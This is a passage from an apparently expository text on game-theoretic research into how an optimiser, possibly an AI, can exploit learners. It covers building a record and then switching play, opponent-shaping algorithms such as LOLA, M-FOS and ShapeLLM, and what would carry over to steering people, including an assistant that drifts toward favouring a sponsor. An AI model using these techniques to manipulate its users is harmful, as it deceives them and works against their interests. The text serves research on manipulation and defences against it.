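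An AI system with enough computing power could in principle reason more levels deep than a person. But the deceivers in these simulations had information that a real system would lack. The level-1 sender knew the receiver's list of types and how often she made random errors. If it had misjudged either, its generous opening might have gained it nothing. The benefit of extra depth also depends on the opponent's depth. In the simulated societies of *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), agents who investigated deception had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. A player several levels above a naive opponent may do worse than a player only one level above.

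The person can also reason more deeply than the AI system. A recommender that takes every click at face value is like the level-0 seller, and Cen's horror fan, who ignores comedies she likes, is like the level-1 buyer. A shop's pricing algorithm could be just as easy to mislead, unless its developers built it to expect such behaviour or it learned from experience that some customers' choices were poor evidence of their tastes.

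None of these simulations included people or measured how deeply a deployed AI system reasons about its users. An AI may be able to exploit someone without such reasoning. Alon and colleagues note that most research on deceptive AI concerns systems that learn to deceive by trial and error, without a model of the other player's mind. The machine in the third cursor experiment also steered people without a model of them.

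## Which learners can be exploited in a repeated game

Players in an interactive POMDP model each other, but many people have no model of an AI system and go by experience, like the shopping customer with her running average. Computer scientists study this situation as a repeated game between a *learner*, who chooses her actions by a fixed learning rule, and an *optimiser*, who knows the rule and plans around it. If the AI is the optimiser and the person is the learner, the AI can sometimes get a higher payoff by changing its behaviour at the right time than it could from any commitment.

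### Regret and running totals

Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between the bus, the train and a bike. A good trip is worth 1 to her and a bad one 0. For five days only the bus is good, and for the next five only the bike is. She takes the bus for the first five days and the train for the rest, so she earns 5.

*External regret* compares her total with that of the best single option. Taking the bus every day would have earned 5, and so would the bike, so her external regret is 0. *Swap regret* lets her replace each option separately, on all the days she chose it. Replacing the train with the bike would have earned her 5 more, so her swap regret is 5. If the optimiser plays $a_t$ in round $t$, the learner plays $b_t$, and $u$ is the learner's payoff, the two measures are

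$$\text{external: } \max_b \sum_t \big[u(a_t,b) - u(a_t,b_t)\big] \qquad\qquad \text{swap: } \max_\pi \sum_t \big[u(a_t,\pi(b_t)) - u(a_t,b_t)\big]$$

where $\pi$ assigns a replacement to each action. A *no-regret* learner's external regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. A *no-swap-regret* learner's swap regret per round does the same, which is a stronger guarantee.

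A *mean-based* learner tracks the total that each action would have earned if played in every round so far, and rarely plays an action whose total is far behind. In a game of $T$ rounds, if an action trails another by more than $\gamma T$, for some small $\gamma$, the learner plays it with a probability of at most $\gamma$. With $T = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.04$, a mean-based commuter would take the train with a probability of at most 4 per cent on the eleventh day, because the train is 5 points behind, which is more than $\gamma T = 4$. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which plays each action with a probability proportional to a weight that grows exponentially with the action's total.

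### A steady optimiser gets its Stackelberg value

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under a mild condition on the game, an optimiser can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner. The optimiser only has to play nearly the mixed strategy it would have committed to as Stackelberg leader.

In the shopping game, the AI can recommend the suitable product 51 per cent of the time. Following a recommendation is then worth 0.51 to the customer on average and ignoring it is worth 0.49, so each one she ignores adds 0.02 to her regret. If her regret over a million rounds is at most 1,000, she can ignore at most 50,000 recommendations, or 5 per cent. The AI earns 2.49 on average from each recommendation she follows.

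The customer learns the odds from experience, so nobody has to tell her. In the repeated game, the AI can therefore get this payoff by behaving consistently and waiting for her to learn, without the public commitment it needed in the one-shot game.

### Building up a record, then changing play

Deng and colleagues also give a game in which the optimiser can do better by changing its play halfway through. Each cell lists the optimiser's payoff first. The 0.1 stands for a small bonus that they leave as a variable.

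| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimiser wants the learner to play Right while it plays Bottom, but her best response to Bottom is Mid. If it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, she plays Mid and it gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it gets at most 0 on average, whatever she plays. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

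Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far and breaks ties in the optimiser's favour. The optimiser plays Top for the first 500 rounds and Bottom for the last 500.

| Rounds | Optimiser plays | Learner plays | Her totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end | Optimiser earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 |
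| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 |

The optimiser earns nothing in the first phase, but by the end of it Mid's total payoff for the learner is 500 points below Right's. Once the optimiser switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds and the learner moves to Right. Mid would now earn her one point more per round than Right, but its total takes the whole second half of the game to catch up. The optimiser averages 0.9 per round, although no commitment could earn it more than 0. It has to know roughly how long the game will last, because in a longer game the learner would eventually switch to Mid and the optimiser would then lose 2 per round.

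The gain comes entirely from the order of play. If the optimiser played the same 500 Tops and 500 Bottoms in random order, the learner would play Right about as often against Top as against Bottom, and the optimiser would earn about 0 at best.

The learner earns 50 in the first phase, loses 50 in the second and gets nothing in the third, for a total of 0. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned her 0, and Left would have earned −450, so her external regret is exactly 0. External regret does not detect the exploitation because it compares her total only with what a single fixed action would have earned, and the best action differs between the two halves of the game. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) points out that it also takes the sequence of payoffs as given, whereas the optimiser chooses that sequence strategically.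 Her swap regret, by contrast, is 450, one point for each round in which she played Right instead of Mid.

This exploitation is exact, because the learning rule, the optimiser's plan and its gain over the best commitment are all explicit. It is also manipulation, since the plan works only while the learner is wrong about how the optimiser now behaves. Her record is accurate, like that of the woman in Ettinger and Jehiel's example, but it combines two periods that she would need to keep apart. Her preferences never change. She earns 0, the same as under the optimiser's best commitment, but she could have earned 450 points by noticing the change.

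A learner who always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far is not quite a no-regret learner, because an opponent could make that action the wrong one every time. Standard algorithms avoid this by randomising. Deng and colleagues prove that the two-phase plan works against every mean-based learner, with losses that become negligible in long games.

A seller can use a similar plan against a mean-based bidder in repeated auctions. The seller starts with low prices, so the bidder learns to bid aggressively, and then raises prices (Durmann and Kleber, 2026, *Mean-based algorithms*). In some other games, both sides can gain when the optimiser varies its play.

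### Learners against whom changing play gains nothing

Deng and colleagues prove that an optimiser can't beat its Stackelberg value by more than a negligible amount per round against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the learner plays Right, the optimiser's moves form some mixture of Top and Bottom. If she has no swap regret, Right is a best response to that mixture, so the optimiser earns no more per round than it could by committing to the mixture. The same argument applies separately to the rounds where she plays Left and those where she plays Mid. The learner in the example did have swap regret, because the optimiser played only Bottom in the Right rounds and Right is not a best response to Bottom.

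Low external regret is enough if the learner has only two actions. For the shopping customer, replacing every "follow" with "ignore" is the same as always ignoring, so low external regret also means low swap regret. If she is a no-regret learner, the AI therefore can't average more than 2.5 against her in the long run. Low external regret is also enough in any game where the two payoffs always add up to the same total, such as a zero-sum game.

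Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022), in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*, prove a converse, that if a learning rule has swap regret $R$ against some sequence of payoffs, then in some game an optimiser can earn a total of $R/2$ more than its Stackelberg value would give it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) calls a learning algorithm *manipulable* if, in some game, the optimiser's average advantage over its Stackelberg value doesn't vanish. A no-regret learner is therefore *non-manipulable* exactly when it has no swap regret.

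Mansour and colleagues describe an efficient rule of this kind, due to Blum and Mansour, whose swap regret grows in proportion to $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ for $N$ actions and $T$ rounds. With three actions and 1,000 rounds, this is about 57, ignoring a constant factor, compared with 450 in the example.

A non-manipulable learner can still do badly. If the shopping AI and its customer both use no-swap-regret rules, they settle into the game's Nash equilibrium. If the AI stops learning and plays close to its best commitment, the customer learns to best-respond. She then does worse than at the equilibrium while the AI does better, just as when the AI commits in the one-shot game.

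Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023), in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, show that this incentive to stop learning is common. In almost every game without a pure Nash equilibrium (one in which neither player randomises), if both players use no-swap-regret rules, at least one could do significantly better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy.

### What the optimiser has to find out

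Knowing the learner's rule and payoffs doesn't make the best plan easy to find. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can always come within a small fixed loss per round of the best sequence of actions. The result covers every deterministic mean-based rule for which $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough. But it is a worst-case result, and a profitable plan can still be as simple as playing Top and then Bottom. In zero-sum games, the optimiser can get close to the best result by responding to the learner's current probabilities in each round.

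An optimiser that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover them, which it can do by playing one mixed strategy until she settles on a response, then trying another. Brown and colleagues show that this can be very slow against a mean-based learner, because each test may have to outweigh her whole history of play. If the first test took ten rounds and each later one had to last as long as all the play before it, twenty tests would take more than five million rounds.

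In some games, the number of rounds an optimiser needs to find the Stackelberg strategy grows exponentially with its number of actions against one mean-based learner, but only polynomially against any no-swap-regret learner. A long memory can therefore make a learner's payoffs harder to discover, but also make the learner easier to exploit if the optimiser already knows them.

Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, prove that an optimiser who doesn't know the learner's payoffs cannot always learn enough to earn its Stackelberg value. They describe two games that differ only in the learner's payoffs. For any strategy the optimiser uses, some no-regret learner keeps the optimiser's average payoff a fixed amount below its Stackelberg value in one of the two games. Such a learner can sometimes act misleadingly as long as her total regret stays low, much like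 the customer who misled an AI about the best commitment by exaggerating the value of ignoring recommendations. Brown and colleagues get more favourable results for the optimiser because they require the learner's regret to stay low throughout the game.

Knowing something about a learner's learning rule can be enough to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues consider a learner with two actions who always shifts towards the better response to the optimiser's last move. Suppose the shopping AI doesn't know how reliable it must be before the customer starts to follow its recommendations. It can test a reliability of one half, see which way she shifts, and then keep testing the middle of the remaining range. Seven tests locate her threshold to within 0.01, and the AI can then stay slightly above it. This method assumes that the AI can see the probabilities with which she chooses. With a real customer,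 it would have to estimate them from many individual choices.

### Several learners at once

Additional learners can make it harder for the optimiser to get even its Stackelberg value. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) casts a human as the optimiser and algorithms as the learners. In one example, two algorithms each get 1 if they coordinate on either of two outcomes. The human can't influence them, and gets 1 from one outcome and 0 from the other. Her Stackelberg value is 1 if she can count on the outcome she prefers, but two no-regret algorithms may settle on the other one and stay there. D'Andrea proves that an optimiser facing several no-swap-regret learners can still secure a more cautious value, calculated by assuming that they coordinate in the way that is worst for the optimiser.

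Several learners can be exploitable together even when none of them would be alone. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an optimiser and two learners each choose 0 or 1 in every round. Each learner gets 1 for matching the optimiser, and the optimiser gets 1 if the learners choose different numbers. Both learners use Blum and Mansour's rule, so neither has swap regret in the long run.

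If the optimiser alternates between 0 and 1, neither number ever leads by more than one round. Each learner stays close to even odds, and because they randomise independently, they choose different numbers about half the time. If the optimiser flips a fair coin each round instead, one number usually pulls ahead by chance. Both learners see the same history and favour the same number, so they agree more often. If each chooses 1 with probability 0.6, for example, they differ only 48 per cent of the time. Collina and colleagues prove that every fixed mixture earns the optimiser less than alternating does.

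The optimiser's gain in this example is small. The proof guarantees only about 0.00001 per round over the best fixed mixture, while a rough calculation from the learners' update rule gives about 0.014 over a fair coin. The example shows that guarantees for individual learners don't always protect them as a group, but it doesn't show how much an optimiser could gain in a realistic case.

Collina and colleagues also construct rules that protect the learners jointly while keeping each one's swap regret low. The rules steer average play towards a target set, which contains the outcomes in which the optimiser plays a fixed mixture and the learners play a Nash equilibrium among themselves, and averages of such outcomes. In each round, the learners compute a Nash equilibrium of an auxiliary game in which they keep their real payoffs but the optimiser is rewarded for pushing play further from the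 target set. By playing their parts of this equilibrium, the learners keep the distance between average play and the target set below $\sqrt{2/T}$ after $T$ rounds, or 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further adjustment lets the optimiser reach every outcome in the target set with a fixed mixture or an average of fixed mixtures, so it gains nothing by varying its play.

Finding a Nash equilibrium in every round takes a lot of computation, and Collina and colleagues show that, in general, the learners can't avoid this. They imagine an optimiser that can earn whatever either of two learners would gain by switching to another action. It earns nothing only if the learners are at a Nash equilibrium. If learners could efficiently protect themselves against every such optimiser, their method could also be used to find approximate Nash equilibria efficiently, which most theorists believe is impossible.

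The joint guarantee also requires the learners to know each other's payoffs, see the optimiser's moves and agree on their rules in advance. They don't need a shared private source of randomness. If they had one, they could act as a single learner, and the usual no-swap-regret guarantee would be enough.

### Which rules do people resemble?

These results are about algorithms, and applying them to people requires interpretation. In the example of Deng and colleagues, Top might stand for an assistant that gives reliable answers, Bottom for one that has begun to favour a sponsor, and Mid for checking what it says. If checking has been a waste of time for months, a user who judges by her whole experience will keep skipping it long after the assistant has changed. Not every payoff in the example fits this story, but the delay arises in the same way. The group result gives a joint guarantee that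 users of a large platform could not obtain, because they could hardly know each other's payoffs or agree on a common rule.

Most people give recent experiences more weight than old ones. Suppose the learner in the example counted only the latest 20 rounds. After the switch to Bottom, she would play Left twice and Right nine times, and then move to Mid. The optimiser would earn 18 instead of 900, and to repeat the trick it would have to lose more than 18 rebuilding Left's record. But an opponent can find a sequence of payoffs on which this learning rule picks the wrong action every time. The rule can therefore have high swap regret, and by Mansour's result an optimiser can exploit it in some other game.

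The experiments on people described earlier offer only hints about how people learn. Participants in the cursor experiment adjusted to each new rule within a short trial, which suggests a short memory, at least for a bar moving in front of them. Participants in the music-player experiment changed their behaviour after hearing how the algorithm supposedly worked but before it had recommended anything, which no rule based only on past payoffs explains. Later experiments, in which trained adversaries steered people's choices, test more directly whether an AI can exploit the way people learn.

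People also usually see only the result of the option they chose. Durmann and Kleber prove that, with such limited feedback, a mean-based learner's $\gamma$ can't shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds so far. She therefore needs about four times as many rounds to halve the difference in average payoff that she can reliably detect. Someone who consults an assistant twenty times about a mortgage may never play enough rounds for a long-run guarantee to be much use.

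Deng's game could test how a participant learns. An experimenter could play Top for 500 rounds, then switch to Bottom and count the rounds until the participant tries Mid. A learner who weighs her whole history equally would take about 500 rounds, and one with a 20-round memory would take 11. A participant who knew the payoffs and suspected a plan might try Mid after the first round of Bottom.

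## Opponent shaping: algorithms that steer another learner's updates

In Deng's game, the optimiser plays Top and then Bottom, a plan that its designers worked out by hand. *Opponent shaping* algorithms find such plans themselves. A shaper chooses its behaviour to influence how another learner will update. The "opponent" can be any other player, even one with the same interests. Researchers first developed these algorithms to get artificial learners to cooperate.

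### Two learners who treat each other as fixed

The standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Agent 1's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so in a single round both defect and get −2, although both would get −1 by cooperating. Repeating the game makes cooperation possible. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, so defecting against it gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round.

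Learners don't necessarily discover this. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) paired *naive learners*, which repeatedly adjust their policies to raise their own expected return as if the other's policy were fixed. The pairs learned to defect and averaged a payoff of −1.98 per round.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose agent 2 cooperates with probability $y$ in every round. Agent 1 cooperates with probability $p$ if agent 2 cooperated in the previous round, and with probability $q$ if it defected. Agent 1's overall rate of cooperation is $x = yp + (1-y)q$, and the average payoffs are

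$$V^1 = -2 - x + 2y \qquad\qquad V^2 = -2 - y + 2x$$

With $y$ held fixed, increasing $p$ or $q$ lowers agent 1's payoff, so a naive agent 1 reduces both. Agent 2's payoff changes with $y$ at the rate $2(p-q) - 1$, so agent 2 gains from cooperating only if agent 1 rewards cooperation by keeping $p$ more than 0.5 above $q$. A naive agent 1 has no reason to create that gap, because it ignores how $p$ and $q$ affect what agent 2 will learn.

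### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues' algorithm, called LOLA after the paper's title, takes this effect into account. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two policies. LOLA evaluates agent 1's return after agent 2's next naive step, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, this return is approximately

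$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$$

Agent 1 can influence $\Delta\theta^2$, because agent 2's gradient depends on $\theta^1$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$, with the last factor held constant, gives agent 1's own update:

$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

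The first term is the naive update with step size $\delta$. The second is how much agent 1 gains when agent 2's parameters move, multiplied by how much agent 1 can change that movement.

In the simplified game, suppose $p$, $q$ and $y$ all start at 0.5, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.25$. Agent 1's payoff rises at a rate of 2 as $y$ rises. Increasing $p$ raises agent 2's incentive to cooperate, also at a rate of 2, and increasing $q$ lowers it at the same rate. The updates are

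$$\Delta p = 0.1\,(-0.5 + 0.25 \times 2 \times 2) = 0.05 \qquad \Delta q = 0.1\,(-0.5 - 0.25 \times 2 \times 2) = -0.15$$

A naive agent 1 would have lowered both probabilities to 0.45. With LOLA, $p$ rises to 0.55 and $q$ falls to 0.35, which changes agent 2's incentive from −1 to −0.6. Agent 2 still learns to defect, but more slowly. If the two keep updating in turn, agent 1 reaches $p \approx 0.65$ and $q \approx 0.05$ on its third update, and agent 2 starts learning to cooperate.

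Play eventually settles near $p = 0.5$, $q = 0$ and $y = 0.75$. Agent 2 now cooperates three-quarters of the time but still gets −2, the same as under mutual defection. Agent 1 gets about −0.88, which is more than it would get from mutual cooperation. Like the shopping assistant that was just reliable enough, agent 1 rewards agent 2 only as much as it needs to. LOLA's update uses agent 2's payoff only to predict what agent 2 will learn.

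Agent 2 has no way to retaliate in this simplified game. In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, each agent's policy had five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two LOLA agents mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged about −1.06. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the naive learner got −1.54. Both did better than a pair of naive learners, although the LOLA agent gained more.

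LOLA needs agent 2's parameters, payoffs and step size. Foerster and colleagues also tested a version that estimates the parameters from agent 2's past actions. In their test, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid, gain a point for any coin they pick up, and lose two points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. LOLA agents with access to each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. Those that estimated the parameters did so about 60 per cent of the time, while naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

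### Repairs to LOLA

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself. This can be disastrous in Chicken, where two drivers head for each other. A driver who swerves loses a little, but both lose 100 if they crash. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) found that LOLA averaged 0.94 against a naive learner, which it pushed into swerving, but two LOLA agents kept driving straight and averaged about −86.

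COLA is designed to make the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. Stable opponent shaping blends LOLA with a rule that has stronger convergence guarantees. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) addresses a different flaw, which is that LOLA's update depends on how the policy is parameterized. Its method limits how much the agent's behaviour changes at each step, instead of how much its parameters change.

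These methods still look only a few updates ahead. M-FOS, an alternative from Lu and colleagues, treats the other agent's whole course of learning as a *meta-game* in which each move is a complete episode of the original game. M-FOS picks a policy for the episode, the other agent plays against it and updates, and then M-FOS picks its next policy. It learns by trial and error which sequence of policies earns the most reward over 100 updates, so it needs no formula for how the other agent learns.

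In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS averaged −0.51 against a naive learner, which averaged −2.14. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between partly rewarding it and defecting. The learner was always adjusting to a policy that M-FOS was about to abandon. The learner would have averaged at least −2 by defecting throughout.

Lu and colleagues also tested M-FOS on an opponent that sees the next policy in advance and best-responds to it. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, using a strategy close to *extortion*, which makes cooperation the other player's best option but keeps most of the gain for the extortioner. This opponent makes no mistake, so extortion works through commitment, like the rule $m = \frac{5}{11}h$ in the cursor experiment. The naive learner's loss instead depends on a false belief that M-FOS will keep playing the same way, so it fits the working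 definition of manipulation.

M-FOS also seemed to exploit LOLA, scoring −0.73 against LOLA's −2.09. This result is less robust than it appears in the main table, because Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisation methods and reported the better one. With the other method, the scores were −1.03 and −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

Two M-FOS agents trained together mostly reached tit-for-tat and averaged −1.01. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with another M-FOS agent. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS commonly learns to exploit naive learners but learns reciprocity when it trains against another shaper.

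### Shaping through action values and advantages

Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, avoid simulating the other learner's updates. They assume that agent 2 chooses actions according to their *action values*, $Q^2(s,b)$, meaning the total payoff that agent 2 can expect after taking action $b$ in situation $s$:

$$\pi^2(b\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

Agent 2 cooperates half the time if it values cooperating and defecting equally, and 73 per cent of the time if it values cooperating by 1 more. Agent 1 can make cooperating more valuable to agent 2 by cooperating after agent 2 cooperates and defecting after it defects. To work out the effect, agent 1 needs agent 2's action values or its own estimate of them, which requires knowing agent 2's payoffs. In the Coin Game, LOQA agents learned to cooperate with each other and lost little to an agent that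 always defected. Training took two hours, compared with eight for the proximal version of LOLA.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce the same idea to a short formula. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than the player's average in that situation. An ordinary policy-gradient learner makes actions with positive advantages more likely. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage, $A^1_t$, with

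$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far, and $A^2_t$ measures how good the current outcome is for agent 2.

Suppose $\beta = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, and there has been one earlier round. Agent 1 is considering an action with an advantage of −0.5 for itself and 1 for agent 2. If agent 1's advantage in the earlier round was 1, then $A^* = -0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.31$, and the action becomes more likely. If it was −1, then $A^* = -1.31$, and the action becomes less likely. The formula rewards agent 1 for helping agents that have benefited it and for withholding help from those that have not. Agents trained with it in the prisoner's dilemma learn something close to tit-for-tat.

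Duque and colleagues prove that LOQA's shaping term has the same form apart from a scaling factor, and that LOLA's is similar under certain conditions. They also prove that the added term vanishes when the agents are at a Nash equilibrium. This makes the method stable, but it also means the term won't move two agents out of mutual defection once they have settled there.

| Method | What it must know about the other learner | How it expects the other to learn |
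|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Policy parameters, or an estimate of them; payoffs; step size | One naive gradient step |
| M-FOS | Current policy in matrix games; only past play in the Coin Game | No fixed rule; M-FOS finds out by repeated trials |
| LOQA | Action values, or an estimate of them; payoffs | Moves towards actions with higher values |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimated advantages, which require payoffs | Moves towards actions with higher values |

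*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applies Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk over 100 years. In the original simulation, even investors who cared almost exclusively about sustainability hardly changed the outcome. The researchers therefore made spending on mitigation 70 times as effective, which created a conflict between private and collective interests. In this version, agents using Advantage Alignment spent less on mitigation and ended with more total wealth than ordinary learners, including those with added environmental incentives.

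The paper attributes this partly to a bias early in training. Agents that are still improving tend to do better than they expect, which makes the sum in the formula positive and favours actions that benefit others. But all the companies shared one set of parameters, all the investors shared another, and every agent used the method, so the experiment doesn't show that one company could steer others that learned in their own way.

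### A language model that shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tests whether one language model can shape another just by playing games with it. Both players are copies of Gemma 2, a small model with about two billion parameters, and each moves by producing a single token, such as "C" or "D". The paper's algorithm, ShapeLLM, adapts the meta-game approach.

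The naive learner's prompt describes the game and gives the last round's moves. The learner updates its parameters after every episode of 20 rounds. The shaper also receives a running count of how often each outcome has occurred, which carries over from one episode to the next. It updates only after a trial of five episodes, so it can observe how the learner's behaviour changes between updates and learn to influence those changes without access to the learner's parameters.

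In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies (zero-sum) | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
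| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the shaper sharply reduced how often it cooperated, held that rate steady while the learner kept cooperating, and then slowly cut most of its remaining cooperation. The learner ended up almost always cooperating with a player that almost always defected, although defecting would have given it a payoff of at least 1 per round. Garcia Segura and colleagues got similar results with learners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time.

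It is less clear why the learner never escaped. One possibility is that once it had almost stopped defecting, it had almost no data on what defecting would earn. A learner that explored more might have recovered. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long the exploitation would last against a learner that kept updating.

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether extra information alone gave the shaper its advantage. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes so far in each episode. That learner gained nothing in the prisoner's dilemma or matching pennies, and its apparent gain in Chicken depended on how the players started. The test rules out a simple informational advantage, but it doesn't separate the effect of the shaper's longer memory from that of its slower schedule. In the main prisoner's dilemma experiment, the shaper's learning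 rate was also a tenth of the learner's. In the cursor experiments, the slower player led merely because the other adapted faster, and a similar effect could explain part of the shaper's advantage.

The last two rows of the table show shaping that helps the learner. In the stag hunt, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but hunting hare is safer. Nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while the shaper reliably brought its partner to stag. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left all other payoffs unchanged. The learner's average rose from 0.10 to 2.86. The algorithm was the same in both cases, so its effect on the learner depended on the shaper's payoffs.

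Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried giving the shaper a benevolent objective, rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs. Cooperating was then better for the shaper whatever the learner did, so the learner could defect without being punished. In the new equilibrium, the shaper cooperates and the learner exploits it.

Other work trains language models to reciprocate. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* applies Advantage Alignment to a seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The trained agents cooperated with themselves and with agents that always cooperated, and defected against agents that always defected. Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, show that an agent can be shaped even when its parameters don't change. Agents they trained against varied partners learned to adapt to a new partner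 within an episode, which made them vulnerable to extortion. When two such agents each tried to shape how the other adapted, they ended up cooperating.

### What would carry over to a person

None of these experiments included people. The nearest equivalent with people is the third cursor experiment, a small meta-game in which the machine steered them close to its own optimum. But the machine adjusted only one number, and its final rule worked by commitment. It did not have to keep switching policies to stay ahead of the person, as M-FOS did with the naive learner.

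A more ambitious shaper would need to know how the person learns. LOLA relies on the other learner's parameters and step size, which nobody can read from a person. LOQA and Advantage Alignment need the person's payoffs, so an AI would first have to infer what she wants from her behavior, which depends on assumptions about how rational she is. M-FOS and ShapeLLM don't need a model of the learner, but they require a very large amount of practice instead. One ShapeLLM trial contains 500 rounds across its parallel games, and training ran for 200 to 300 epochs. Someone who consulted an assistant once a day would need more than a year to complete 500 rounds.

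A company with millions of users could get around this by treating each new user as another trial. It would learn a strategy that works on the average new user but might fail with people who learn differently. A designer could also practise on a simulated person first, as in experiments with adversaries trained on models of human choice, though the strategy's success would then depend on how accurate the simulation was.

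The artificial learners also have to keep playing, whereas a person can leave. In the simplified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper's best fixed rule is to set $q = 0$ and $p$ just above 0.5. Agent 2 then always cooperates and gets about −2, while the shaper gets about −0.5. If agent 2 could leave for an alternative worth −1.5 per round, the shaper would have to raise $p$ to 0.75 to keep it, and the shaper's payoff would fall to −0.75. A good alternative therefore protects even someone who can't tell she is being shaped, as long as she notices how badly she is doing. It protects her less if leaving is hard or if the losses appear only later.

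People can also try to shape the AI, as some users of recommender systems do when they choose what to like. Two shapers may learn to cooperate, as two M-FOS agents did, or they may do great damage, as two LOLA agents did in Chicken. Either could happen when a user bluffs a system that is trying to shape her.

Shaping can succeed without influencing preferences. In LOLA, $\theta^2$ determines only what agent 2 does, and agent 2's payoffs stay fixed, whereas in the model of Carroll and colleagues, $\theta$ determines how Bob evaluates outcomes. If agent 1 stopped rewarding cooperation, so that $p = q$, agent 2's learning rule would take it back to defection, but an agent that had come to value cooperation for its own sake would continue to cooperate. Withdrawing the incentive could therefore test whether a person's preferences have changed, although a habit could also outlast the incentive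 for a while.

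## Experiments in which trained adversaries steered people's choices

Shaping algorithms such as M-FOS need far more practice games than any person would play. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (*PNAS*, 2020), Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan avoided this problem by training an AI adversary against a simulated person and then testing it on real people. The study is the most direct evidence so far that a machine can exploit the way people learn.

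### Practising on a simulated person

Dezfouli and colleagues first fitted a small recurrent neural network to records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions. A recurrent network has an internal state that it updates after every trial, here from the person's last action, the reward and what is on the screen. From this state it gives each possible next action a probability $\pi$. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\Theta$ to minimise

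$$L(\Theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log \pi^n_t(a^n_t)$$

where $a^n_t$ is what person $n$ actually did on trial $t$. The loss is large when the network gave a low probability to the action the person took.

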